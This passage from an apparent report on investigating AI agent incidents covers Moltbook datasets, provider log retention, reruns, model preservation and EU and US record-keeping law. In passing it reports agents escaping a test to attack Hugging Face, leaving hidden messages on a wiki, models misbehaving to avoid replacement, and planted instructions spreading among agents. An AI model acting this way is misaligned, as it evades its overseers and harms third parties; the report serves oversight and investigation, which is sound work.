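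Publishers mainly worry that AI companies will take content from the Archive that they can't take from the publishers directly. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes Robert Hahn, who handles licensing at the Guardian, as saying that many AI businesses want "readily available, structured databases of content". The New York Times, one of several publishers suing AI companies over training, raises a similar concern. In The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, calls the worry "unfounded" because the Archive limits bulk downloads. His answer is reasonable, but publishers would have to trust controls that they do not run. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objects that blocking the Archive erases part of the historical record over a dispute that libraries did not start.

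Other site owners turn bots away for simpler reasons. Techdirt notes that AI bots can slow a website or knock it offline, and that extra capacity costs money. Agents that request one page tens of thousands of times, as some did at Vanderbilt University, give owners another reason to block crawlers, including those that might have recorded what the agents were reading.

An investigator feels the loss when a transcript contains only the address of a page and the page has since changed.

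### Six datasets of one forum

Moltbook is public and fairly small, and researchers began copying it within days of its launch. Gautam and colleagues built the Moltbook Observatory Archive, one of several copies. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses a 40-day crawl to study whether agents on the site behave like a society. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 12 days and examines what happens to a model trained on the posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the longest period, more than eight months. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) uses a copy of the first three weeks, and *Moltbook Dataset with Annotations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a small early dataset labeled for topic and toxicity.

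| Dataset | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January – 14 April | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | Ask for the newest 50 posts every two minutes |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | Continuous crawl, then a second visit to 7,243 busy threads |
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January – 7 February | 232,000 | 2.2 million | Page through the public feeds to the end, then open every post |
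| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January – 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | Ask for new posts continuously, then page through each thread |
| *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* | 28 January – 17 February | 7.9 million | 10.7 million | One snapshot |
| Jiang and colleagues | 27 – 31 January | 44,376 | None | Labelled posts without their authors' names |

The snapshot's 7.9 million posts in three weeks are hard to reconcile with the longer crawl's 4.2 million in eight months. Either the snapshot counts some posts more than once, or the crawl is missing several million. The first is more likely, because De Marzo and colleagues report that they caught essentially all the posts from the launch weeks. Determining how many posts Moltbook had in February would still require information from Meta, because the outside datasets are not enough.

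### Fifty posts every two minutes

By default, the Observatory requests 50 posts every two minutes, which limits it to 36,000 posts a day. The median day in March and April had 20,421 posts, well below that limit.

On 9 February, though, Gautam and colleagues list 371,085 posts, which is about 258 a minute, or 515 between one request and the next. The collector would have received the newest 50 and missed the other 465. Its daily maximum of 36,000 posts is 9.7% of the total, which matches their estimate that they caught fewer than 10% of that day's posts.

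At that pace, 50 posts represent about 12 seconds of activity, so the collector would have captured 12 seconds in every 120, or about 10% of the site's activity. Suppose an agent posted a harmful instruction that day and 20 others later repeated it, each at an unrelated moment. The collector would have had a 10% chance of capturing the original and about an 88% chance (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 20) of capturing at least one copy. An investigator would probably learn that the instruction had spread, but would probably misidentify the account that first posted it.

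The published files may, however, contain much more of 9 February than the estimated tenth. Gautam and colleagues present that day's figure of 371,085 posts as computed from the archive itself, and a collector limited to 36,000 posts a day could not have stored that many. The archive's total also seems too high for that limit. If the 45 days of March and April had about 20,400 posts each, they account for some 920,000, and the other 1.7 million must come from the first 33 days, an average of more than 51,000 a day. So the collector must have run faster than its default at times or gone back for older posts. Anyone with the dataset can check by counting the rows for 9 February.

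The surge looks real. Brach and colleagues collected 232,000 posts up to 7 February, and an early version of De Marzo and colleagues' crawl contained 760,000 up to 9 February. Allowing for differences in method, the gap suggests about half a million posts in two days. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of only 148,897 posts a day, on 11 and 12 February, so their crawl probably missed a large part of the surge.

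The collector can miss posts even on ordinary days, because agents do not post evenly. A day with 20,421 posts averages about 28 every two minutes, well below the limit of 50, but a single account can post much faster than that. Zerhoudi and colleagues found one that had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. If a script like that publishes 60 posts in one burst, the collector's next request will miss at least ten. Gautam and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their spring coverage when they describe it as near-complete.

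Paging backwards would solve this. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* requested 100 posts at a time, using a marker in each reply to get the next, older page. Collecting all of 9 February this way would take about 3,700 requests. But paging finds only posts that still exist, whereas frequent polling may save a post before its author deletes it. A collector that polls every two minutes, and each time pages back until it reaches a post it already has, gets most of the benefit of both.

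### The missing comments

Comments matter to an investigation because a reply is often the only public sign that an agent acted on a post. In the Observatory's data, 728,759 posts are listed as having comments, but the archive has at least one comment for only 173,157 of them (23.8%). The collector started gathering comments only on 2 February, and its requests for them shared a limited allowance with all its other requests. The 23.8% figure overstates coverage, since a thread with 5,000 comments counts as covered if the archive has one of them.

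Zerhoudi and colleagues collected half as many posts as the Observatory but more than five times as many comments, from about half as many days. This is probably because they visited 7,243 busy threads a second time. Those threads are only 0.55% of their posts, but a few threads hold most of Moltbook's comments. In De Marzo and colleagues' larger dataset, the 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments have about 62% of all comments. A collector that opens each thread once and takes only the first batch of comments will therefore get nearly all the quiet threads but miss most of the comments on the platform.

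Moltbook's interface made this worse by returning at most 100 comments per request after the first few days. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early network study, reports that requests for further comments on busy threads could return the same ones again. Even with the second visit, Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered only 25,786 comments from the most-commented post they describe, which had a listed total of 99,463.

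Much of what is missing is probably junk. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. Those posts account for roughly 10 million comments, about half of everything they collected. Their analysis leaves out the flooded posts, but the full crawl they published includes them, so someone investigating a flood should start from the crawl files rather than the paper's charts.

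### When an update erases the evidence

The Observatory revisits recent posts to collect new scores and comment counts, but its export keeps only the newest version of each post. The export doesn't show how many records were merged or what changed between them.

An archive that keeps only the latest version of a post can make agents appear to endorse text they were not responding to. In a hypothetical case, an agent posts a harmless tip about tidying log files at 10:00 on a Monday. The collector saves it two minutes later, and by noon 200 agents have praised it. On Thursday the agent replaces the tip with an instruction to delete the logs. The collector fetches the post again on Friday, and the export replaces Monday's record with Friday's. The archive now shows a dangerous instruction dated 10:00 on Monday, followed by praise from 200 agents that was meant for the original tip.

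The Friday record has a correct creation time and a correct text, but the text does not date from that time. The only warning is a separate field with the time of the last fetch. A missing record would do less damage, because an investigator could notice the gap. Scores have the same problem. To find out whether a post became popular before or after other accounts copied it, an investigator needs its score at several moments, and the export has only one.

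Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not track these changes and plan to improve the export. Tracking them would take little extra storage, since a program needs to save a new copy only when the text or score changes. *moltbook data repository*, a volunteer project to catalogue agents that resist shutdown or avoid oversight, instead set out to publish complete dumps every few minutes. A series of dumps preserves edits as long as somebody keeps the old ones.

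Cleaning the data can also remove evidence. Jiang and colleagues removed authors' names to protect privacy, so their dataset can't be used to tell whether one account or many posted the same text. Brach and colleagues replaced spam with a marker, though this and their other removals affected fewer than one field in 10,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues added a useful field that the Observatory lacks, which records whether a post has been deleted.

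### The instructions behind the posts

Some of the best evidence about Moltbook comes from three files that most of these datasets leave out. An agent that joins the site installs a file called skill.md, which contains instructions to download a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and carry out the steps in it. Whoever edits heartbeat.md can therefore change, within hours, what thousands of agents do. A third file, rules.md, sets limits.

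Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 copies of these files in the Wayback Machine, captured between 30 January and 5 March: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md. They compared each copy with the one before, found six changes and looked at what agents did in the days before and after each change.

The clearest result concerns an 8 February rule that limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average new agent's first-day actions fell from 32.91 to 3.96. The saved file contains the rule, which is a simple explanation for the drop. An investigator with only the posts and comments would have seen the sudden change and might have looked for a more complicated explanation in what the agents were telling one another.

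Other results are weaker because something else changed at the same time. After skill.md banned cryptocurrency promotion in the site's main community on 14 February, such posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that total posts fell by about 80% and that most of the decline would have happened without the ban. On 25 February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before a post became visible, and in the same update relaxed its advice on whom to follow. Posts then rose by 160%, and outside observers can't tell how much each change contributed.

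Twelve copies of heartbeat.md in five weeks is also a thin record for a file that agents were downloading every half hour. If Moltbook changed the file and changed it back between two copies, the archive doesn't show it. Posting fell by almost half around the time the file was completely redesigned, but Zerhoudi and colleagues can date the redesign only to about 1 March. Saving the three files every ten minutes would have been more useful than collecting another hundred thousand posts about cryptocurrency. A small program could have done this with little effort, and it would have dated the redesign to within ten minutes.

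### After the sale to Meta

Collection continued after Meta bought Moltbook in March. Gautam and colleagues' documented release extends five weeks past the announcement, and they saw no break in the number of posts around that date. In May, Brach and colleagues listed the Observatory at 2.73 million posts, so it was still growing. De Marzo and colleagues were still collecting in October and describe their public dataset as continuously updated.

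Their coverage has declined, though. From June onwards the crawler captured about 85% of new posts as they appeared, and its record of comments on the oldest posts is incomplete. By October the site had roughly 10,000 new posts a day, far fewer than in February, so a surge in posting does not explain the lower coverage.

All of this depends on Meta leaving the interface open, and Gautam and colleagues warn that changes in access policy could affect future collection. Even without banning archivists, Meta might stop them by lowering the limit on requests or requiring a login.

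### What only the platform can answer

The public datasets are good at showing roughly when a phrase became common, which communities it appeared in and how many accounts repeated it, but much worse at showing how one agent's behaviour led to another's.

| Question | What outsiders have | What the platform's records could add |
|---|---|---|
| Who posted an instruction first? | The earliest post that a collector caught | Earlier posts that were missed or deleted |
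| What did the post say when others copied it? | Often only its latest text | Every edit, with the time |
| Which agents read it? | Only those that replied or repeated it | Requests for the post, by account |
| Did it also travel privately? | Nothing | Direct messages between agents |
| Did one person run the accounts? | Names and linked X accounts | Registration records and network addresses |
| Who removed a post, and why? | At most, a sign that it is gone | The moderation log |

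Public data can also mislead investigators about ownership. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) linked to Moltbook agents. Only eight of these accounts had more than one agent, and the researchers concluded that there were no bot farms. Wiz counted far fewer owners, about 17,000, using Moltbook's exposed database. Both counts may be accurate, since they cover different sets of accounts and different dates. But an investigator with only the public profiles could mistake one owner's accounts for many independent ones.

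Reading is the hardest activity to reconstruct from outside the platform. An agent can read a post and follow its advice on its owner's laptop without ever replying, and no crawler will record that anything happened. Even when agents do post, it can be unclear what they read. Suppose one agent publishes an instruction at 10:00, a second repeats it at 10:05 and a third at 10:20. If each checks the site every half hour, the timestamps don't show which post the third agent copied. It could have read the second agent's post just before acting, or read the original at 10:01 and taken 19 minutes to act. Moltbook's request logs would show which posts the third agent had fetched, and the agent's transcript, if the owner still has it, would show which one it was working from.

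## How long do companies keep agent logs and old models?

Default settings mainly determine how long an agent's owner keeps its transcripts and how long the model's provider keeps the matching requests. The most common default is 30 days.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard retention periods. The periods for programming interfaces (APIs) and hosted agents come mainly from OpenAI's data guide for developers and Anthropic's *API and data retention*, both current in November 2026. The periods for consumer chats come from two help pages without a fixed date, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

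| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Requests through the API | Up to 30 days in safety logs | Up to 30 days; at least 30 for the Fable and Mythos models |
| Agents that the company hosts | Developer platform: safety logs for 30 days, saved state until the customer deletes it. ChatGPT agent: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 90 days | Until the customer deletes the transcript |
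| Content flagged for safety | Longer than 30 days if "reasonably necessary", with no fixed limit | Up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven |
| Customers with zero data retention | No prompts or replies in the safety logs, with exceptions | No prompts or replies once the API has answered, with exceptions |

Most of these periods are maximums. Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, and its developer documentation says they are not retained by default. The exceptions are the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, currently the Fable and Mythos families, for which 30 days is a minimum. An investigator who arrives 20 days after the requests were made can therefore expect to find those of a Fable agent, but requests to another Claude model may already be gone.

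Anthropic keeps flagged content for two years, but this helps only if an automatic classifier flags the content. In the wiki incident, the agents' first successful edits were lists of links, which a classifier for dangerous requests would probably not have flagged. A court can also order a provider to suspend the deletion of logs, as one did with ChatGPT logs in 2025.

Hosted agents leave a longer record because customers need to resume their sessions. OpenAI also keeps the screenshots that ChatGPT's agent takes as it browses, so an investigator might see a web page as it looked at the time. But OpenAI deletes the files in a hosted container when the container expires, so a customer may still have the transcript of an agent editing a file but no longer have the file.

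Which company has the logs also depends on how the customer gets access to the model. If a customer uses Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, Anthropic processes the data. If the customer uses it through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages on its own cloud, Amazon or Google processes the data under its own rules. An investigator who asks Anthropic for a Bedrock customer's prompts may lose several of the 30 days before learning that the request should have gone to Amazon.

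### Zero data retention

Businesses that don't want an AI company to store their data can request zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider keeps no prompts or replies after it has answered. If a ZDR customer's agent misbehaves, the only transcript is the one the customer saved.

Neither company offers ZDR for the agents it hosts on its developer platform. A customer with ZDR can still use these agents, but the company stores their sessions in the normal way.

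In June 2026 Anthropic also excluded its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from ZDR. It argued that sophisticated attacks can be spread over many requests, so its monitoring has to cover past requests. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put business at risk. OpenAI's head of product policy illustrated the same problem to Axios with the example of someone who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

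OpenAI announced a different remedy in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). With its Private Safety Processing, the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under an encryption key that only the customer has. Automated systems compare related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

After customers objected to the 30-day rule, Anthropic relaxed it for some of them. It still keeps 30 days of data for Mythos and Fable 5.1 by default, so CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. For a limited time, eligible customers can use zero data retention (ZDR) with the Fable models for their own internal applications. Anthropic then wants to move them to a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

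These arrangements are better for investigators than plain ZDR because the customer has to store the text somewhere, but worse than a log at the provider when an incident involves many customers. If one planted instruction reached agents at forty firms, OpenAI might receive forty similar alerts, but investigators would need all forty firms' cooperation to read what the agents had read. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but it has to give written notice first and cannot recover text it never stored.

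### Transcripts on users' own machines

Coding agents also leave a record on the user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code saves a plain-text transcript of each session in a local folder, including the contents of files it reads and the output of commands it runs. It deletes these transcripts after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. The developer Simon Willison, who had 379 megabytes of them, called the deletion "nasty" and advised readers to set the retention period to 99,999 days, or about 274 years (Willison, 2025).

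Anthropic's guide to the local folder describes several details that matter to an investigator:

- Claude Code deletes old transcripts while somebody is using it. Anyone who finds a laptop that has been in a drawer for two months should copy the folder before opening the program.
- The clean-up does not touch the agent's memory files. An instruction can stay in memory for a year after the transcript that showed where it came from has gone.
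- Transcripts of sessions started in Anthropic's desktop app have no age limit by default, although older versions deleted those too.
- Temporary files that the agent wrote along the way last as long as the transcript, unless the operating system clears them first, for example at a restart.

Users can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. Anthropic suggests this, or keeping them for a shorter period, to people who worry about passwords in the files. This is sound security advice, but it means that transcripts an investigator would want are deleted sooner or never written.

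In the OpenClaw version that Gruber and Hilgert tested, transcripts survived even when the user deleted the session. If Ben's agent in the earlier example had been Claude Code with its default settings, its transcript would have expired before he noticed the missing mail.

Organisations may have a copy that lasts much longer. They can retrieve records of their use of Claude through Anthropic's Compliance API, which keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions from users' machines for six years by default. It does not capture sessions covered by zero data retention (ZDR). If consumers let Anthropic train on their data, the company may keep their chats and coding sessions for up to five years, but without the users' identities, so it would be difficult to find one person's agent among them.

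### Thirty days and the known delays

The agents in the Hugging Face attack and the wiki incident belonged to OpenAI, so none of the retention periods for customers applied to them. The dates still show which logs would have remained if a customer's agents had behaved the same way and the provider had kept exactly 30 days of logs.

| From | To | Days | What the log would still have contained |
|---|---|---|---|
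| Start of the Hugging Face break-in, 9 July | OpenAI traces it to its own tests, 20 July | 11 | Everything |
| First known wiki edit, 11 May | First visits from OpenAI-related addresses, 21 June | 41 | All but the first 11 days or so |
| First note on OpenAI's package server, 12 May | OpenAI traces the attack to its own tests, 20 July | 69 | Nothing from before 20 June |
| First known wiki edit, 11 May | Public report, 4 September | 116 | Nothing from the agents' time on the wiki |

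The 9 July date is from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI was quick enough if we count from that date. But the agents had learned to leave one another messages two months earlier, and a log that always deletes its oldest day would lose the records from that period first.

Whether a provider's logs survive depends on how soon somebody becomes suspicious enough to stop the deletion. Anthropic, for example, exempts data under safety investigation from its 30-day limit. In the wiki incident, a provider would have had to act by 10 June to save its logs of the first edit, and the earliest sign that anyone at OpenAI had noticed came 11 days later.

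None of these customer documents sets a retention period for transcripts from a company's own training and testing, the kind of work that produced both incidents. OpenAI kept its July test transcripts for at least five weeks, since METR and Redwood Research read them in mid-August. But that incident was already under investigation, so this doesn't show how long OpenAI keeps transcripts from ordinary training runs. Anthropic went further after Claude models acted outside their instructions in cybersecurity exercises, and published a transcript so that others could analyse it. Each of its incidents involved a single agent, so one transcript records far more of what happened than it would in an ecosystem.

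The cost of storage is unlikely to stop companies from keeping training records. Suppose a model makes 10 million attempts at tasks during training, averaging 100,000 tokens each. At 4 bytes a token, the records would fill 4 terabytes before compression, which would cost $80 a month at the price of 2 cents per gigabyte assumed earlier. Companies have stronger reasons to delete or restrict these records, which show how they train their models and may contain other people's data.

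### Running the failure again

Even complete logs may not show why an agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating AI behaviour, points out that a harmful action alone does not show that a model knowingly worked against its developer. Researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found more innocent explanations. An agent that deletes a log file could be hiding something or freeing disk space. Investigators can test these explanations by running the agent again with one thing changed, such as giving it a disk with plenty of room.

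Dehghantanha and Homayoun list what a faithful rerun needs besides the prompt: the model version, how the software prepared the input, the generation settings and random seed, the state of the tools and of any searched documents, and any routing that chooses which model handles a request. If any of these is missing, investigators can't tell whether a different result comes from their own change or from the missing item.

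Even with everything in place, results vary. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Small differences grow over a long run, because a different command returns a different result, which changes what the agent does next. If each step had a 99% chance of matching the original, a run of 200 steps would match all the way through about 13% of the time. A run of 1,000 steps would do so about once in 23,000 attempts.

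Investigators can avoid most of this by starting just before the failure. They give the model the recorded transcript up to that point and ask for the next step, perhaps 500 times. If the model breaks into a server in 150 of these trials, but in only 5 of another 500 with one message removed, that message probably made a difference. The test requires everything in the model's context, including its chain of thought. Outsiders who use Claude or Gemini usually have only a summary of that reasoning, so perhaps only the provider can run the test properly.

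Tools are harder to restore. Investigators can play back the recorded results of tool calls, but if the model makes a call it did not make in the original run, they need a working copy of the website, database or package server as it was that day. Some services will no longer exist. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026, so nobody can faithfully repeat the run of an agent that used it that summer.

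### Retired models

Providers regularly withdraw old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists current and recently retired models, acknowledges that researchers lose access to models when they are retired.

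Storing a model costs much less than serving it, because serving requires keeping specialised chips available. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which costs $40 a month to store at the same assumed price. A company can therefore retire a model from public use and still keep it for an inquiry.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it deploys for "significant internal use" from then on, for as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons include research on past models, some users' attachment to them and the models' possible welfare. It also wants to reduce the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave to avoid being replaced, as some Claude models have done in tests. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports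 that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model.

The commitment is valuable to investigators, but it has limits. A model that exists only in training, or that a few researchers test for a week, may not count as in significant internal use. Yet an unreleased model under test did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Anthropic also has not promised to keep intermediate checkpoints, which would help to show when in training a behaviour first appeared. A thousand checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model would cost $40,000 a month to store, so a company would have a reason to delete some of them. Preserving the weights also doesn't give anyone outside the company a right to run them. And the commitment doesn't mention system prompts, tool code or settings, without which the preserved model may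 behave differently.

Models with downloadable weights are simpler to preserve. An owner whose OpenClaw agent runs on Llama 3.3 70B can keep the exact weights even if Meta later stops offering them. They take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### A receipt for the model version

Preserved weights help only if investigators know which version to load. A provider can update the model behind an unchanged name without telling its customers. OpenAI offers some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, which helps narrow down the version. But a dated name is still the provider's own label, and it doesn't identify the settings used or the documents the agent retrieved.

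Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposed remedy, which they call model version attestation, is so far a description of what investigators need and not a finished mechanism. It could work roughly like this:

1. The provider computes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. With each reply, it sends a receipt containing this hash, the time, the settings, and hashes of the request, the retrieved material and the reply.
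3. The provider signs the receipt digitally, so nobody can alter it later without the change showing.
4. After an incident, an investigator checks that the saved transcript matches the receipt. The provider then loads the preserved model and shows that its hash matches too.

Such a receipt would be a few hundred bytes and contain none of the conversation, so a provider could issue it even to customers with ZDR. The customer would still have it long after the provider had deleted its own logs. The signature would stop the provider from later changing its account of which model it ran, though it would not prove that the account was true.

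### What METR asked for

METR published its own list of what investigators need, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026, the day before its staff first visited OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR could draw on its Frontier Risk Report from May, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

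Such an inquiry would first establish what happened: which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in training, and ask whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. METR wants outside investigators to have four kinds of access for this:

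- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data by AI classifiers, to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training

An investigator might have a model read every training transcript and mark those in which an agent used a channel it had not been given. If these cases became common after a certain week, the company could check what it had begun to reward then. METR also suggests removing part of the training data, training again and comparing the results. This would give the strongest evidence about causes, but it would be very expensive for a large model and is possible only if the company has kept the data and a checkpoint to start from.

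METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and proposes narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. At OpenAI, METR's staff got transcripts and interviews, but not the locked-away research model or the training data.

Companies have good reasons to restrict access to a model that has broken out of its test environment. Reproducing the behaviour means giving the model tools and a target again, after the first attempt to contain it failed. Each extra copy of the weights is also another that could be stolen, and attackers also target investigators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

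These risks are a reason not to send the weights to an outside laboratory. They are a weaker reason to avoid supervised reruns inside the company, on machines with no internet connection and with recorded or simulated tool results. Investigators could choose the tests and read the outputs without holding the weights. The tests would be less realistic, and investigators would have to rely on the company to load the right model, so a signed receipt would be useful here too.

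## What does the law require companies to keep?

Companies mostly choose how long to keep their records, but some laws require makers and users of certain AI systems to keep records at all times. In the United States, a company must also keep anything relevant to a lawsuit once it can anticipate one. That duty has probably mattered more in the agent incidents of 2026.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit. AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

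The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Other articles specify who must keep those records.

| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documents for ten years after the system goes on the market | The same dates |
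| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider about serious incidents | The same dates |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards companies need were late. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole model range, so if a company sells one unit in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones without the required logging.

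Six months is a useful minimum, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it may run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly, for example through small changes to an agent's memory. They also note that the Act doesn't require specific entries for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other systems, the logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system, and the provider decides what that requires.

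*Article 19* (activeMind.legal) and *Article 26* (European Commission) require companies to keep only the logs under their control. If a deployer uses a model with zero data retention, the provider has no prompts to keep and the deployer must keep its own logs. The operator of a website the agent visits has no duty under these articles, even if the site's server log is the only independent record of what the agent did.

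### Reporting an incident under Article 73

A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The European Commission's *Article 73* shortens this to ten days if somebody has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Article 73 also protects evidence. The provider has to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This resembles the rule that protects aircraft wreckage but is much weaker, because the provider doesn't need the authorities' permission. It also covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a company that wipes a machine to stop an attack could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

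The amendments did not postpone Article 73, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't take effect until December 2027. Until then, it probably applies to few or no systems.

Even once the duty to report serious incidents applies, many agent failures will fall outside it. A serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that a compromise without harm does not trigger the duty. If an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory and the owner finds them before they do damage, the provider does not have to report the attack.

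### Would the Act have covered the agents of 2026?

In the earlier example, Ana's OpenClaw agent passes on bad advice and Ben's agent deletes his mail. Neither owner would have to keep anything, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A company that used the same agent to tidy its mailboxes would have no logging duty either, because tidying mail isn't a listed use.

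By contrast, a company that used the agent to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* explains that this happens when a company puts a general-purpose system to a use the Act lists as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, several agents that together influence one such decision count as a single system. The law firm Freshfields adds that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding such uses in its terms of service.

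Moltbook would almost certainly not be high-risk, because it is a forum and publishing posts by agents isn't a listed use. If a high-risk agent read a harmful post there, the company using the agent would have to keep the agent's log, but these articles would not require Meta to keep the post.

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). The exclusion covers most of what happened at OpenAI, where an unreleased research model did most of the damage during a test. There is an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but it probably wasn't written for a test that was meant to be isolated and escaped by accident. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the same test, because OpenAI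 had already released it.

Sol may fall under a separate duty in Article 55, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models whatever their use. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act sets no retention period for this material, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a minimum of five years. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the code recognises that companies can't gather everything about an incident afterwards.

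The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance, and fine a company that disobeys. This power could be more useful than any fixed retention period. It covers AI built into the largest online platforms and systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT's agent. An OpenClaw agent running on Claude would normally not be covered, because different organisations made the agent software and the model.

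### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest rules are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Unlike the EU's rules on logs, it applies regardless of how anyone uses the model or whether the developer has released it, so it can cover an unreleased research model. Running a social network for agents, or running an agent on another company's model, does not by itself bring anyone under the law.

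A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

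Whether the Hugging Face attack meets that definition is debatable. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to make them hack programs, not deceive OpenAI. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the attack did not show an increase in risks of that size.

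New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the rewritten law gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have been better for investigators, because it required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. SB 53 has no such requirement.

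Reporting an incident and keeping the evidence are separate duties, and the American laws concentrate on reporting.

| Law | Must the company report an incident? | Must it keep the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Within 15 days, or sooner for the worst incidents | Logs for at least six months, once that rule applies |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | It must document the incident, but the Act sets no period |
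| SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only the unredacted text of documents it has published, for five years |
| RAISE Act | Within 72 hours | It has no general duty to keep transcripts |

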